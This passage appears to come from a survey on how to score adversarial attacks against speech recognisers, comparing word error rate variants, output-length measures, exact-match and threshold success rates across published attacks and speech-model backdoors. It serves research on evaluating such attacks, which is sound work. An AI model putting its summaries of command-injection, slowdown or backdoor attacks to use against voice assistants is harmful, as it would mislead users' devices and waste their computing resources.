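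A drawback of truncation is that the score depends on where the extra words are. In the Albuquerque demonstration by Liu and colleagues, the recogniser put five extra words in front of a correctly transcribed seven-word question. Truncation leaves those five words and the first two of the question, so every word is in the wrong place and the rate is 100 percent. If the five extra words had come after the question, truncation would have removed them all and the rate would have been 0. The plain word error rate is 71 percent in both cases.

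### Match error rate and word information lost

The two measures that Morris and colleagues propose use the whole output. Match error rate counts the same errors as word error rate but divides them by everything in the alignment, including the insertions:

$$\text{MER} = \frac{S + D + I}{H + S + D + I}$$

$H$ is again the number of correct words. Each insertion adds one to both the numerator and the denominator, so the rate cannot exceed 100 percent, and it reaches 100 percent only if no word is correct.

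Word information lost combines two proportions:

$$\text{WIL} = 1 - \frac{H^2}{N \cdot M} = 1 - \frac{H}{N} \cdot \frac{H}{M}$$

$H/N$ is the share of reference words that the recogniser got right, and $H/M$ is the share of output words that are right. If the recogniser outputs nothing, $H/M$ is zero divided by zero. *An Information Theoretic Measure of Sequence Recognition Performance* (Morris, 2003), which introduced the formula, sets the preserved information to zero whenever no word is right, so an empty output counts as 100 percent information loss.

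For the command "open the front door", the methods give:

| Output transcript | Plain rate | Capped | Truncated | Match error rate | Word information lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| please do not open the front door until the guests have left | 200% | 100% | 100% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| please open the front door for the guests | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

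The plain rate ranks the twelve-word output as worse than silence. Match error rate and word information lost reverse the order, which is right for an attacker trying to hide speech from a keyword search. These two measures give the twelve-word output the same score because its only errors are insertions. For the owner of a voice-controlled lock, the two outputs are equally bad because the door stays shut either way, and only the capped and truncated rates score them equally.

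Word information lost is based on information theory. Morris starts from a table of how often the recogniser turned each spoken word into each output word, with an extra row for insertions and an extra column for deletions. One can use such a table to calculate mutual information, which measures how much a reader can learn from the output about what the speaker said. Researchers usually publish only the totals $H$, $S$, $D$ and $I$, so Morris spreads these totals evenly over the table. With a large vocabulary, the part of the mutual information that depends on correct words then outweighs the rest. Scaling that part so that a perfect transcript gets 1 leaves $H^2/(N \cdot M)$. Morris admits that this takes many approximations. Like word error rate, the result does not account for meaning, so the "do not" in front of the command counts only as two extra words.

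Morris also objects that word error rate treats insertions and deletions unequally. If the speaker says the twelve-word sentence and the recogniser writes only "open the front door", the eight deletions over twelve reference words give a rate of 66.7 percent. If the two texts are swapped, the eight insertions over four reference words give 200 percent. Match error rate and word information lost are 66.7 percent in both cases.

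Whether inserted and missing words should count equally depends on the application, according to McCowan, Moore and colleagues (2005) in *On the Use of Information Retrieval Measures for Speech Recognition Evaluation*. They suggest reporting two measures from the study of search engines, recall ($H/N$) and precision ($H/M$). The twelve-word output has a recall of 100 percent because it contains the whole command, and a precision of 33 percent because two thirds of its words are wrong.

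The bounded measures, match error rate and word information lost, can vary with the choice among tied alignments, while word error rate does not. In the earlier example from Borgholt and colleagues, all the tied alignments give a word error rate of 100 percent. Match error rate and word information lost are also 100 percent for the alignments with no correct words, but they are 83.3 and 95 percent for those that match "worth". Badly damaged transcripts often have such ties, so a study that uses these measures should name its scoring software.

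Comparison with other work is a bigger practical problem. Morris concedes that there is little point in a measure that most other researchers cannot relate to their own results. Calculating it is easy, since common software already includes it (Lightning AI's *Match Error Rate* documents one version), and readers can convert between the two rates if they know the insertions:

$$\text{MER} = \frac{\text{WER}}{1 + I/N}$$

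Converting word error rate to match error rate changes little at ordinary error rates. Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 15.4 percent on the poetry recordings of Wright and colleagues, with 5.6 points from insertions, which gives a match error rate of 14.6 percent. The choice of measure therefore hardly affects results on clean audio, but it can greatly change how strong an attack looks.

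### Scoring transcripts that run on

In *MORE*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) designed an attack to make the transcript both wrong and very long, so that the recogniser wastes time and computing power. An unlimited word error rate would mix the two effects, so they truncated each output to the length of the reference and capped any rate still above 100 percent. They reported the average output length separately, in tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that Whisper outputs one at a time.

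They compared their attack with several others on 500 recordings from LibriSpeech and 500 from LJ-Speech, another collection of read speech. One of the others is projected gradient descent, a standard method that here aims only at wrong words. Another is the attack that Haque, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *SlothSpeech*, designed only to make the output longer. On LibriSpeech, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 35 decibels, the smallest and largest of the five Whisper models gave these results:

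| Attack | Error rate, Whisper tiny | Tokens, Whisper tiny | Error rate, Whisper large | Tokens, Whisper large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (clean audio) | 6.66% | 21.84 | 3.01% | 21.84 |
| projected gradient descent | 93.17% | 35.02 | 33.33% | 21.80 |
| SlothSpeech | 46.80% | 119.38 | 34.21% | 79.78 |
| MORE | 91.01% | 296.28 | 53.72% | 301.47 |

The published error rate for Whisper tiny under MORE is 91.01 percent, but the output is over 13 times as long as on clean audio. If the references are about 22 tokens long, the length difference alone implies a plain error rate of more than 1,200 percent. This estimate is approximate because the lengths are averages and a token is not always a whole word.

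The lower number is more informative here. It shows that projected gradient descent garbled the start of the transcript as thoroughly as MORE did, at 93.17 percent, and that MORE also makes the transcript longer. Without the limit on error rates, MORE would have looked many times stronger at making the transcript wrong. The limit is also useful for Whisper large, where SlothSpeech and projected gradient descent have nearly equal error rates but produce transcripts of very different lengths.

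The method works less well in another experiment by Gao and colleagues. They removed parts of the attack and tested the rest on LJ-Speech to find out what each part contributes. A version that kept only the part encouraging repetition produced an average of 270.21 tokens, compared with 18.55 on clean audio. Its error rate was 6.97 percent, close to the clean rate of 5.34 percent. Gao and colleagues call this a complete failure to damage accuracy.

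The recogniser got the opening words almost entirely right, but most people would not call a transcript accurate if it is more than 14 times its proper length. The length difference implies a plain word error rate of more than 1,350 percent. If the spoken words are all there and everything else is extra, the match error rate is about 93 percent. Two scores that both stay between 0 and 100 percent can therefore put the same transcripts at opposite ends of the scale, because the truncated rate reflects only whether the speaker's words are there at the start, while the match error rate measures how much of the whole text is wrong.

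One of the printed transcripts shows how far the methods can differ on a single recording. The speaker says, in eleven words, "The Roman type of all these printers is similar in character." Under the SlothSpeech attack, the recogniser writes "The Roman type of all these" twice and then "We're still in a learning career" four times, 36 words in total. Seven words are correct (the first six and one "in"), four are substitutions and 25 are insertions. The scores are:

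| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| plain word error rate | 29/11 | 263.6% |
| capped | | 100% |
| word information lost | 1 − 49/396 | 87.6% |
| match error rate | 29/36 | 80.6% |
| rate published by Gao and colleagues | | 72.73% |
| plain rate after cutting the output to 11 words | 5/11 | 45.5% |

The published figure equals eight errors over eleven words, but a simple cut after eleven words leaves only five errors. In another sample, the recogniser writes a 31-word sentence almost correctly and then repeats "Yeah, you're not" about twenty times. Cutting that output after 31 words leaves five errors, or 16.13 percent, which matches the published figure. The paper says only that the researchers truncated the output to match the length of the reference, which is not enough to explain the difference. A simple cut at the reference's word count would also make the additional cap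 unnecessary. Anyone who wants to compare a new attack with these results would need the scoring code.

### Output length as a second measure

Gao and colleagues report the output length in the column next to their truncated rate, so they can argue that truncation leaves out no information. Length is also worth measuring in itself. They found that Whisper large's running time rises almost in proportion to the number of output tokens, and they estimate that their attack multiplies the computation per recording by 10 to 14. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of attacks that slow models down, treats this kind of slowdown as a threat to availability, meaning that users may not get an answer in time even if the answer is right.

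Haque and colleagues counted output tokens and measured the time to a finished transcript instead of using word error rate. On LibriSpeech, their attack raised the Speech2Text recogniser's average output from 22.2 to 1,001 tokens and its average time from 0.2 to 8.7 seconds. Whisper was less affected, going from 23 to 43 tokens and from 0.38 to 0.64 seconds. Random noise of similar size did not noticeably change either recogniser's output length, so the increase came from the design of the perturbation.

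The average of 1,001 tokens equals the maximum the researchers allowed, so every transcript reached the limit, and a higher limit might have produced a larger average. Output length therefore also has a ceiling, set by the software, and authors should state it.

They should also state which direction counts as success. Raina and colleagues try to silence Whisper, so a shorter output means a stronger attack, whereas for Gao and colleagues a longer output means a stronger attack. Length also does not measure the quality of the text. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026), which describes an attack on models that hold spoken conversations, reports a success rate, the average output length and a separate rating of response quality. Removing the part of the attack that preserves meaning raised the first two numbers slightly but lowered the quality rating from 4.75 to 3.92.

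For very long transcripts, reporting a bounded score and the length loses little information compared with reporting the plain rate. As shown earlier, if an output of $M$ words is longer than its reference of $N$ words, the plain rate is between $(M-N)/N$ and $M/N$, a range of 100 percentage points. If the reference has 22 words and the output has 296, the rate must be between 1,245 and 1,345 percent, whatever the words are. Length accounts for almost all of that number, and the rest depends on how many of the speaker's words are missing or wrong, which a bounded score shows more clearly.

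A truncated rate loses more information when the added text is short. It omits five harmful words at the end of a transcript, and those words change the average length too little to notice. Match error rate at least counts them wherever they appear.

Separate averages for error rate and length also don't show which transcripts are wrong and which are long. SlothSpeech's results for Whisper tiny, an average error rate of 46.80 percent and an average length of 119 tokens, could mean that every transcript is about half wrong and more than five times too long, or that nearly half the recordings have useless transcripts of normal length while the rest have correct openings followed by a great deal of extra text. In the second case, more than half the transcripts still contain the speaker's words, which matters a lot to an attacker who wants to hide those words. Publishing the error rate and length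 for each recording would distinguish the two cases.

For an attack that lengthens transcripts, it is therefore better to report output length with match error rate than with a truncated word error rate. Authors can also give the plain word error rate for comparison with other studies, since it uses the same error counts.

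## Counting only transcripts that match the attacker's sentence

The scores described so far give an attack partial credit. But an attacker who wants a voice assistant to carry out a particular command may gain nothing from a nearly correct transcript, so many researchers count a targeted attack as successful only if the output transcript is identical to the target transcript. One wrong word can change how a system responds, even when the error comes from ordinary noise. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives an example in which Whisper transcribed the noisy command "Heat down" as "Feet down", and the language model that had to act on the transcript chose the wrong object and the wrong action.

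In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues define the success rate as

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{N_s}{N_a} \times 100\%$$

where $N_a$ is the number of recordings they test and $N_s$ is the number that the recogniser transcribes correctly. "Correctly" means the original sentence for clean audio and the target sentence for attacked audio.

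Carlini and Wagner (2018) had already used this criterion in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, allowing no misspellings or extra characters. They point out that an attack that turns "test sentence" into "test sentense" does little for the attacker. In *IMPERIO*, a study of attacks played over the air, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) state the same rule in terms of word error rate, counting a real attack as successful only if the rate against the target is 0 percent.

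Another advantage of exact match is that an attack can hardly pass by accident. Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, tested the typewriter-click backdoor described earlier on transcription and on recognising a speaker's emotion. They took one part of an attacked model, froze it, and trained the other parts on clean data. When the frozen part was the language model or the connector that feeds it, the emotion attack still "succeeded" in 17.2 and 19.1 percent of cases. With six emotions to choose from, guessing would succeed in about 17 percent. The transcription attack scored 0.0 percent both times, because no model writes "This is a malicious sentence" by chance. (A zero does not prove that the attack left no trace, since a transcript with four of those five words would also have counted as a failure.)

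### The 100 percent of 2018

Carlini and Wagner reported a success rate of 100 percent. They took 100 recordings from Common Voice, Mozilla's public speech collection, and chose ten wrong sentences at random for each. For every pairing of a recording with a wrong sentence, they found a perturbation that made the recogniser DeepSpeech output that sentence exactly.

That result was striking at the time, but the success rate is not very informative because the limit on loudness was not fixed. The program started with a high limit, lowered it after each exact match, and searched again until it could find no further match. Difficult pairs therefore ended with louder perturbations instead of failures, so differences in difficulty affected the loudness and not the success rate. On average, the peak of the perturbation was 31 decibels below the peak of the recording, with a 95 percent interval of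 15 to 45 decibels.

Qin and colleagues also reached 100 percent attack success, using 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings and a recogniser called Lingvo. Lingvo transcribed only 58.60 percent of the clean recordings without an error. The attack success rate was higher because the attacker, unlike the speaker, could keep adjusting the sound until the transcript was right.

Changing how the recogniser decodes the audio can undo a match. Carlini and Wagner also made quieter perturbations, on average 38 decibels below the recording, but they guarantee that these produce the target sentence only with greedy decoding, where the recogniser picks the most likely character for each short stretch of sound. With beam search, which compares several candidate texts, the output was often closer to the target than the original sentence was, but not identical to it. Exact match scores such an output the same as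 one the attack did not change.

The same problem makes a result from Qin and colleagues hard to interpret. When they ran attacked recordings through software that simulates room echoes, neither their own quietest attack nor Carlini and Wagner's produced any exact matches. They give no word error rate for these two tests, so readers cannot tell whether the transcripts were close to the target or matched what the speaker had said.

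Newer attacks often have success rates below 100 percent without being weaker than earlier ones. Carlini and Wagner made a separate perturbation for each recording and fed the result directly into the recogniser. Liu and colleagues used one sound per recogniser for all recordings and produced the exact target in 93.4 percent of attempts on average.

### From word errors to sentence errors

A low word error rate can go with a modest share of perfect sentences. Suppose the recogniser gets each word right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and adds no extra words. A sentence of $n$ words is then entirely right with probability $p^n$:

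| Chance of getting each word right | 5 words | 10 words | 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

The same attack looks weaker under exact match when the target is longer. Liu and colleagues used one five-word target in their main test, while Qin and colleagues used full sentences from LibriSpeech.

Real errors are not independent. On clean audio, Lingvo had a word error rate of 4.47 percent, or roughly $p = 0.955$. Raina and colleagues counted nearly 18 words per transcript on LibriSpeech. If errors were independent, about 44 percent of 18-word transcripts would be fully correct ($0.955^{18}$), well below the actual 58.60 percent. Some of the difference comes from varying sentence lengths, because the predicted percentage rises more for shorter sentences than it falls for longer ones. If half the sentences had 8 words and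 half had 28, the prediction would rise to 49 percent. The rest of the difference suggests that errors cluster, so that a sentence with one error is likely to have others.

Attacks with the same word error rate can have very different success rates, depending on how the errors are spread across sentences. Suppose an attack targets ten sentences of ten words each, and the transcripts contain ten errors in total, so the word error rate is 10 percent. The success rate is zero if each transcript has one error, but 90 percent if all ten errors are in the same transcript.

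The simulated-room results of Qin and colleagues show this effect on attacked audio. They took 100 recordings and designed new perturbations to survive the echoes, using 1,000 simulated rooms during the search and another 100 for the test. A perfect sentence contributes no errors, so all the errors are in the remaining sentences. If all sentences are equally long, the average error rate in those remaining sentences is

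$$\text{error rate per failed sentence} = \frac{\text{WER}}{1 - N_s/N_a}$$

The last column of this table applies the formula:

| Audio in simulated rooms | Exact matches | Word error rate | Estimated error rate per failed sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 31.37% | 15.42% | 22% |
| attacked | 62.96% | 14.45% | 39% |
| attacked, louder perturbation allowed | 64.64% | 13.83% | 39% |
| attacked, then made less audible | 49.65% | 22.98% | 46% |

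The first two rows have nearly the same word error rate. If errors were independent, 18-word sentences would be entirely correct about 5 percent of the time on clean audio and 6 percent on attacked audio. But the recogniser wrote the attacker's whole sentence twice as often as it wrote the speaker's, because the attack's errors are concentrated in fewer sentences, with more errors in each. Word error rate doesn't capture this difference, which matters to an attacker who needs a complete command.

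The estimate assumes that sentences are equally long, but longer sentences probably fail more often in both rows. For length alone to explain the gap between 22 and 39 percent, the failed targets would have to be about 1.7 times as long as the failed clean sentences, which seems unlikely because Qin and colleagues matched the targets to the originals in length. More plausibly, when an attack fails, the recogniser transcribes the speaker's own words, few of which match the target. The published averages are not enough to confirm this.

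### Which attempts are in the denominator

The 49.65 percent success rate in the last row may not cover all 100 recordings. Qin and colleagues started from the attacked recordings in the second row and tried to make the perturbation harder to hear. They write that the perturbation became much less perceptible in 81 percent of the recordings, which kept a success rate of around 50 percent. The other 19 percent lost their robustness because they never worked in 8 randomly chosen training rooms during the search. The success rate therefore seems to describe only the 81 percent. But the caption of the results table lists 100 examples and no exclusions.

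It is unclear from the published rate of 49.65 percent whether the researchers counted 81 recordings or 100. They must have scored recordings in more than one room, because 100 single attempts would give a whole-number percentage. If they tested each recording in all 100 test rooms, the rate could be based on either 4,022 successes in 8,100 attempts or 4,965 in 10,000, since both round to 49.65 percent.

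If the 49.65 percent success rate covers only the 81 recordings, counting the other 19 as failures lowers it to about 40 percent ($0.81 \times 49.65$). Making the perturbation less audible would then have reduced the success rate by 23 percentage points instead of 13. The 40 percent may be slightly too low, since some of the 19 recordings could still have worked in a few rooms, but it is fairer to compare it with the 62.96 percent, which covers all the recordings.

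Liu and colleagues report average over-the-air success rates of 89.5 percent for replacing the whole transcript and 91.5 percent for inserting a phrase. These averages cover different test conditions, because the insertion average includes twelve combinations of recogniser and location, while the replacement average includes only the seven for which the tables give results.

### When word error rate and success rate disagree

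The *IMPERIO* experiments report both the word error rate against the target and the number of exact matches. One comparison pits a generic attack, which makes no assumptions about the room, against a version adapted to the room where the researchers played the recordings. They prepared 20 attacked recordings for each kind of original sound:

| Original sound | Generic: word error rate | Generic: exact matches | Adapted: word error rate | Adapted: exact matches |
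|---|---|---|---|---|
| speech | 42.2% | 5 of 20 | 65.0% | 2 of 20 |
| music | 61.1% | 1 of 20 | 63.2% | 2 of 20 |
| birdsong | 71.7% | 0 of 20 | 84.5% | 2 of 20 |

Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the word error rate is 0 percent. By that rule, the generic and adapted versions each succeeded with 6 of 60 recordings. This doesn't support their conclusion that the generic version is more likely to succeed, though its lower word error rate in every row does support their claim that it "clearly outperforms" the adapted one. The data also show that an attacker can do without knowledge of the room, which is the more important point, but they don't show that the attacker is better off without it.

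In another comparison, simulating longer echoes during the search lowered the word error rate in the least echoing setting from 42.2 to 33.3 percent, while exact matches fell from 5 of 20 to 2 of 20. These counts are too small to show that the two measures disagree. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about two times in five. Exact match reduces each recording to a yes or no, so it needs many more recordings than word error rate to detect a difference.

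The paper also argues that an attack can be judged by its few successes, because an attacker can prepare many recordings in advance, test them and use one that works, whatever the average error rate of the others. This argument is convincing when the attacker has time to prepare, but less so when they have a single chance with a recording they could not test.

The researchers played each recording five times and counted it as successful if the recogniser transcribed it without an error, apparently at least once. In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) instead reported the share of playings that gave a perfect match. He played each attacked recording ten times through a portable loudspeaker and recorded it with a laptop. His best recording succeeded in 40 percent of playings. If the playings were independent, that recording would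 have a 92 percent chance of matching at least once in five playings ($1 - 0.6^5$), and even one that works one time in ten would have a 41 percent chance. Authors who play a recording repeatedly should state whether their success rate refers to recordings or to playings.

Protopopov's results also show that attacks with a success rate of zero can differ widely in how close they come to the target. Five of the eight versions he tested never produced a perfect match, but their word error rates against the target ranged from 44 to 87 percent. Their phoneme error rates, calculated the same way on individual speech sounds, ranged from 13 to 94 percent.

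The version with 40 percent successes had a word error rate of 9 percent. All ten playings had the same target, so the assumption of equal lengths holds exactly, and the six failures had an average error rate of 15 percent. Many of them must have been close to the target. However, each version's success rate comes from one recording played ten times, so it measures how reliably that recording works, not how many recordings an attacker could make succeed. Ten playings is also a small sample, because a recording that works a quarter of the time would still fail all ten about 6 percent of the time.

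### Inserted phrases

Exact match requires a complete target transcript, which some attackers do not have. In the Albuquerque demonstration described earlier, Liu and colleagues wanted the recogniser to write "Give me a wrong answer" and then transcribe whatever the user said. They could not know the user's words in advance, so they count such an attempt as successful if the transcript begins with the chosen phrase. When they want to replace the whole transcript, they require an exact match.

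The word error rate on the text left after removing the inserted phrase measures how much the attack changed the user's words. The reference is the recogniser's own transcript of the clean audio, so mistakes it would have made anyway do not count against the attack. Across 13 recognisers, the attack averaged a success rate of 97.6 percent and a remaining word error rate of 8.2 percent. It inserted its phrase reliably in both Whisper and non-Whisper models, but the remaining word error rate averaged about 15 percent for the six Whisper models and about 3 percent for the other seven.

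Requiring the whole transcript to match, rather than just the inserted phrase, would make this attack look far weaker. If the remaining text had 18 words, each with an independent 91.8 percent chance of being unchanged, only about 21 percent of transcripts would match completely. The true share would probably be higher because errors cluster, but this criterion would still exclude many transcripts in which the inserted phrase could mislead an assistant.

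One might expect the looser criterion always to give the higher rate, but it does not:

| Recogniser | Inserted phrase: transcript begins with it | Whole transcript replaced: exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Omnilingual, 300 million parameters | 100% | 91.49% |
| Omnilingual, 1 billion parameters | 99.93% | 91.80% |
| Whisper tiny | 99.69% | 95.34% |
| Whisper base | 98.70% | 98.71% |
| Whisper small | 92.11% | 99.59% |
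| Whisper medium | 97.14% | 98.78% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 92.62% | 83.91% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 97.99% | 95.95% |

For Whisper small, the strict criterion gives the higher rate by more than seven percentage points. The two columns describe different attacks with different sounds, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of the criterion. To isolate that effect, one would have to score the same transcripts both ways. (The exact-match column averages 94.4 percent, slightly more than the 93.4 percent that Liu and colleagues give in the text.)

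A related criterion suits attacks that change only a few words. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to a particular person's voice and changes the meaning of what that person says, usually by altering one or two tokens. The researchers score only the tokens the attack is meant to change and ignore transcription errors elsewhere. By this measure, the attack succeeded in 35.0 percent of cases. A model without the backdoor scored 3.4 percent on the same speaker, so this criterion allows some accidental successes, unlike exact match on a whole sentence. Authors who use it should report that baseline.

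### Near misses that still trigger the action

The main objection to exact match is that an assistant may carry out a command even if the transcript differs from the target. Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith (2018), in *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant*, played meaningless words that rhymed with real commands and counted an attempt as successful if the assistant performed the intended action. Several of the transcripts they printed would fail an exact match:

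| Target command | Output transcript | Word error rate against the target | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| turn on light | switch on the light | 67% | light turned on |
| turn off light | turns off the light | 67% | light turned off |
| turn light red | turn lights to red | 67% | light turned red |
| turn light red | turn the lights to red | 100% | light turned red |

Over the air, 4 of 225 attempts triggered the action, and none of the four transcripts matched the target exactly. Exact match would therefore have given a success rate of zero for an attack that did sometimes work. (It was not reliable, since the same sound did not always work again when the researchers replayed it.)

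*Evaluating Synthetic Command Attacks on Smart Voice Assistants* (2024), a study of Amazon's Alexa, also judges success by the command the assistant identified. The researchers assembled nine commands from fragments of speech for each of 20 user profiles. Alexa identified the intended command in 169 of 180 tests (93.9 percent), despite errors in the transcripts. The average word error rate was below 20 percent for most commands and higher for two. The commands were synthetic, not perturbations hidden in other speech, but Alexa's tolerance for small errors would help either kind of attacker.

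Reporting word error rate against the target alongside exact match makes near misses visible. This works well for Protopopov's results, where word error rate separates an attack that almost reached the target from one that came nowhere near it. It also requires no extra data, because a program that checks for a match already has the transcript and the target.

However, word error rate does not show which near misses would work. "Feet down" has an error rate of 50 percent when measured against "Heat down", and it led to the wrong action. "Turn the lights to red" has an error rate of 100 percent but led to the right action. *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (2026), a study of systems that act on speech, therefore compares the resulting action with the original request.

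For attacks on voice assistants, the most direct measure is the share of attempts that trigger the intended action. An exact match does not guarantee that action, because an assistant may also check whose voice it hears. The Alexa researchers recorded a separate confidence score for this check. But testing actions ties the result to one assistant and its current software. Exact match needs only the transcript, so researchers can also use it to compare attacks on recognisers outside any assistant. Publishing the transcripts of failed attempts, as Bispham and colleagues did, would let readers judge those attempts for themselves.

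## Counting an attack as successful above an error threshold

An untargeted attack has no target transcript, so researchers cannot use exact match to judge whether it worked. Many still want a yes-or-no criterion, because an average error rate does not show how many recordings the attack affected. Someone who wants to keep phone calls out of a searchable archive, for example, needs to know how many calls will stay hidden. A count also limits the influence of any one recording, since a transcript that repeats itself endlessly adds only one success.

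The difficulty lies in deciding how wrong a transcript must be. Published thresholds range from a single error to more than half the characters.

### Any error at all

The loosest rule counts an attack as successful if the recogniser's transcript contains any error. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues use this rule in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, where the attack removes weak components of the sound that listeners barely notice. In one test, each recording contained one of the 1,000 most common English words. The rule is a natural choice for such recordings because any wrong transcript of a one-word reference has a word error rate of at least 100 percent. Every threshold from just above zero up to 100 percent therefore gives the same success rate.

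The threshold matters when the attack targets whole sentences. In another test, Abdullah and colleagues altered a single speech sound in a sentence and compared the transcripts from before and after the change. They estimate that in a ten-word sentence, this makes Facebook's Wit recogniser get about seven words wrong, but Google's only two. The any-error rule counts both results as successful attacks, despite the difference in damage.

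The rule for counting success can also affect which errors an attack produces. Abdullah and colleagues search for the smallest change that makes the transcript wrong, which favours transcripts that are only slightly wrong. They note that some wrong transcripts sounded similar to the right ones, and that more distortion could make them less similar.

Wu and Rajan (2022), in *Catch Me If You Can*, adopt the same rule for an attack that alters parts of a recording masked by louder sounds. They also report word error rates, which show what the success rate leaves out. The table compares one version of their attack with that of Abdullah and colleagues on recordings from Common Voice:

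| Recogniser | Abdullah and colleagues: success | Abdullah and colleagues: word error rate | Wu and Rajan: success | Wu and Rajan: word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech | 80% | 39% | 86% | 41% |
| Sphinx | 77% | 44% | 78% | 41% |
| Google | 54% | 14% | 75% | 39% |

On Sphinx, the two measures rank the attacks in opposite orders, though the differences are small. The differences are larger on Google, where Wu and Rajan's newer attack has 1.4 times the success rate of Abdullah and colleagues' attack but 2.8 times the word error rate. Under this rule, a failed attempt has no errors, so if the published word error rates are averages over all recordings, dividing them by the success rates gives the average error rate of the successful attempts. That is 26 percent for Abdullah and colleagues' attack and 52 percent for Wu and Rajan's, whose higher word error rate would then come from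 both more successes and more errors per success.

### Errors that were there before the attack

The main flaw of the any-error rule is that it counts mistakes recognisers would make without an attacker. The recogniser that Qin and colleagues used transcribed 58.60 percent of clean sentences perfectly, so an attack that did nothing would have a success rate of 41.4 percent. In their simulated rooms, where echoes made recognition harder, the rate would be 68.6 percent.

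This starting level depends on the recordings as well as the recogniser. Hossen and Hei (2022), in *aaeCAPTCHA*, tested the same Lingvo model on 500 LibriSpeech recordings of 6 to 12 words, and only 17.8 percent of the clean transcripts had an error. Shorter sentences give a recogniser fewer chances to make an error. The choice of recordings alone could therefore raise an attack's measured success rate by more than 20 percentage points.

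Hossen and Hei have a good reason for using the any-error rule anyway. They add perturbations to audio CAPTCHAs, the tests in which a website asks visitors to type the words they hear, to stop automated programs from passing. They count a test as solved only if every word is right, so one error is enough to keep a program out, and it makes no difference whether the perturbation caused that error. They made the perturbations using DeepSpeech and then tried the same recordings on other recognisers:

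| Recogniser | Clean recordings with an error | Attacked recordings with an error | Share of initially correct transcripts spoiled (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jasper | 15.6% | 95.6% | 94.8% |
| Kaldi | 40.8% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Google Cloud | 38.4% | 82.4% | 71.4% |
| IBM Watson | 36.2% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Wit.ai | 32.0% | 87.8% | 82.1% |

For the website's owner, the 82.4 percent for Google Cloud is the right number, because it is the share of tests that a program using Google Cloud would fail. It overstates the perturbation's effect, because the program would have failed 38.4 percent of the tests without it. The last column estimates the effect on recordings that the recogniser got right when clean. For Google Cloud, correct transcripts fell from 61.6 to 17.6 percent of the total. The attack therefore spoiled at least 71.4 percent of the transcripts that had been correct (44.0 of the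 61.6 percentage points). The true share could be higher, because some of the transcripts that were correct under attack may have been wrong before.

The rule also can't distinguish stronger attacks from weaker ones once every transcript has an error. On DeepSpeech, Hossen and Hei's main method reached 100 percent success with every setting in their results. A smaller perturbation also often reached 100 percent, but its word error rate was usually about 80 percent or below. They wanted more errors than that, so they began their search with a larger perturbation, which gave an average word error rate of about 112 percent.

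### Removing the recogniser's own mistakes

One remedy is to subtract each recording's clean error rate from its rate under attack, and count the attack as successful only if the rise reaches a set minimum. An attack that changes nothing then has a success rate of zero, however poor the recogniser is. The subtraction has to happen separately for each recording, because two averages do not show which transcripts got worse.

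A threshold on the rise in word error rate can miss a harmful attack. Suppose the speaker says "open the front door" and the recogniser writes "open a front door" without an attack and "close the front door" with one. Each transcript has one error in four words, so the rise is zero, although the attack has reversed the command. The threshold can also miss attacks on recordings that the recogniser already transcribes badly. If the transcript without an attack has an error rate of 60 percent, an attack that makes the recogniser output nothing raises the rate by only 40 percentage points, so it would not count as successful under a 50-point threshold.

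The other remedy is to leave out the recordings that the recogniser got wrong before the attack. *SoundBreak* applies it to models that answer questions about videos:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{correct answers that the attack turned wrong}}{\text{answers that were correct before the attack}}$$

This rule would leave 586 of Qin and colleagues' 1,000 clean sentences in the denominator, and an attack that did nothing would score zero. It also avoids the difficulty with "close the front door" by excluding the recording instead of counting it as a failure.

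Abdullah and colleagues considered selecting test recordings by running speech through a good recogniser and discarding any it transcribed incorrectly. They decided against it because the remaining recordings might be unusually clear. Clear speech is probably harder to spoil, so a success rate based only on such recordings may understate the attack's effect on ordinary ones.

The excluded recordings also differ between recognisers. In Hossen and Hei's experiment, 422 of the 500 recordings would remain for Jasper but only 296 for Kaldi. Comparing the two on only the recordings that both got right would be fairer, but that set is smaller still and contains even easier speech.

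For long sentences and poor recording conditions, subtraction seems better because it keeps all the recordings. For short commands and answers to questions, where one error can decide the outcome, counting only the recordings that were transcribed correctly before the attack makes more sense. Anyone who does this should state how many recordings they excluded.

Neither remedy separates the effect of an attack's design from that of ordinary noise. *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series* (2022) reports a success rate of 0.00 without an attack, although the recogniser's character error rate on clean audio was 23.74 percent, so its measure does not count existing errors as successes. But random noise at the same signal-to-noise ratio of 5 decibels had a success rate of 48.25 percent, almost as high as the proposed attack's 50.52 percent. Only a simplified version of the attack, with a success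 rate of 73.64 percent, was clearly better than noise.

### More than half the characters

A higher threshold can restrict success to attacks that seriously damage the transcript. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) designed a single perturbation to spoil the transcript of any recording. They count an attack as successful only if the character error rate exceeds 0.5. They measure errors against the recogniser's own transcript of the clean audio, so an attack that changes nothing has an error rate of zero, and the recogniser's ordinary errors don't need to be subtracted.

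The error threshold is meant to ensure that nobody could work out the original from the transcript. A single error is not enough, as Carlini and Wagner's example of "test sentence" misspelled as "test sentense" shows. One of 13 characters is wrong, a character error rate of about 8 percent, but one of two words is wrong, a word error rate of 50 percent. Counting characters therefore keeps a spelling mistake from being counted as serious damage.

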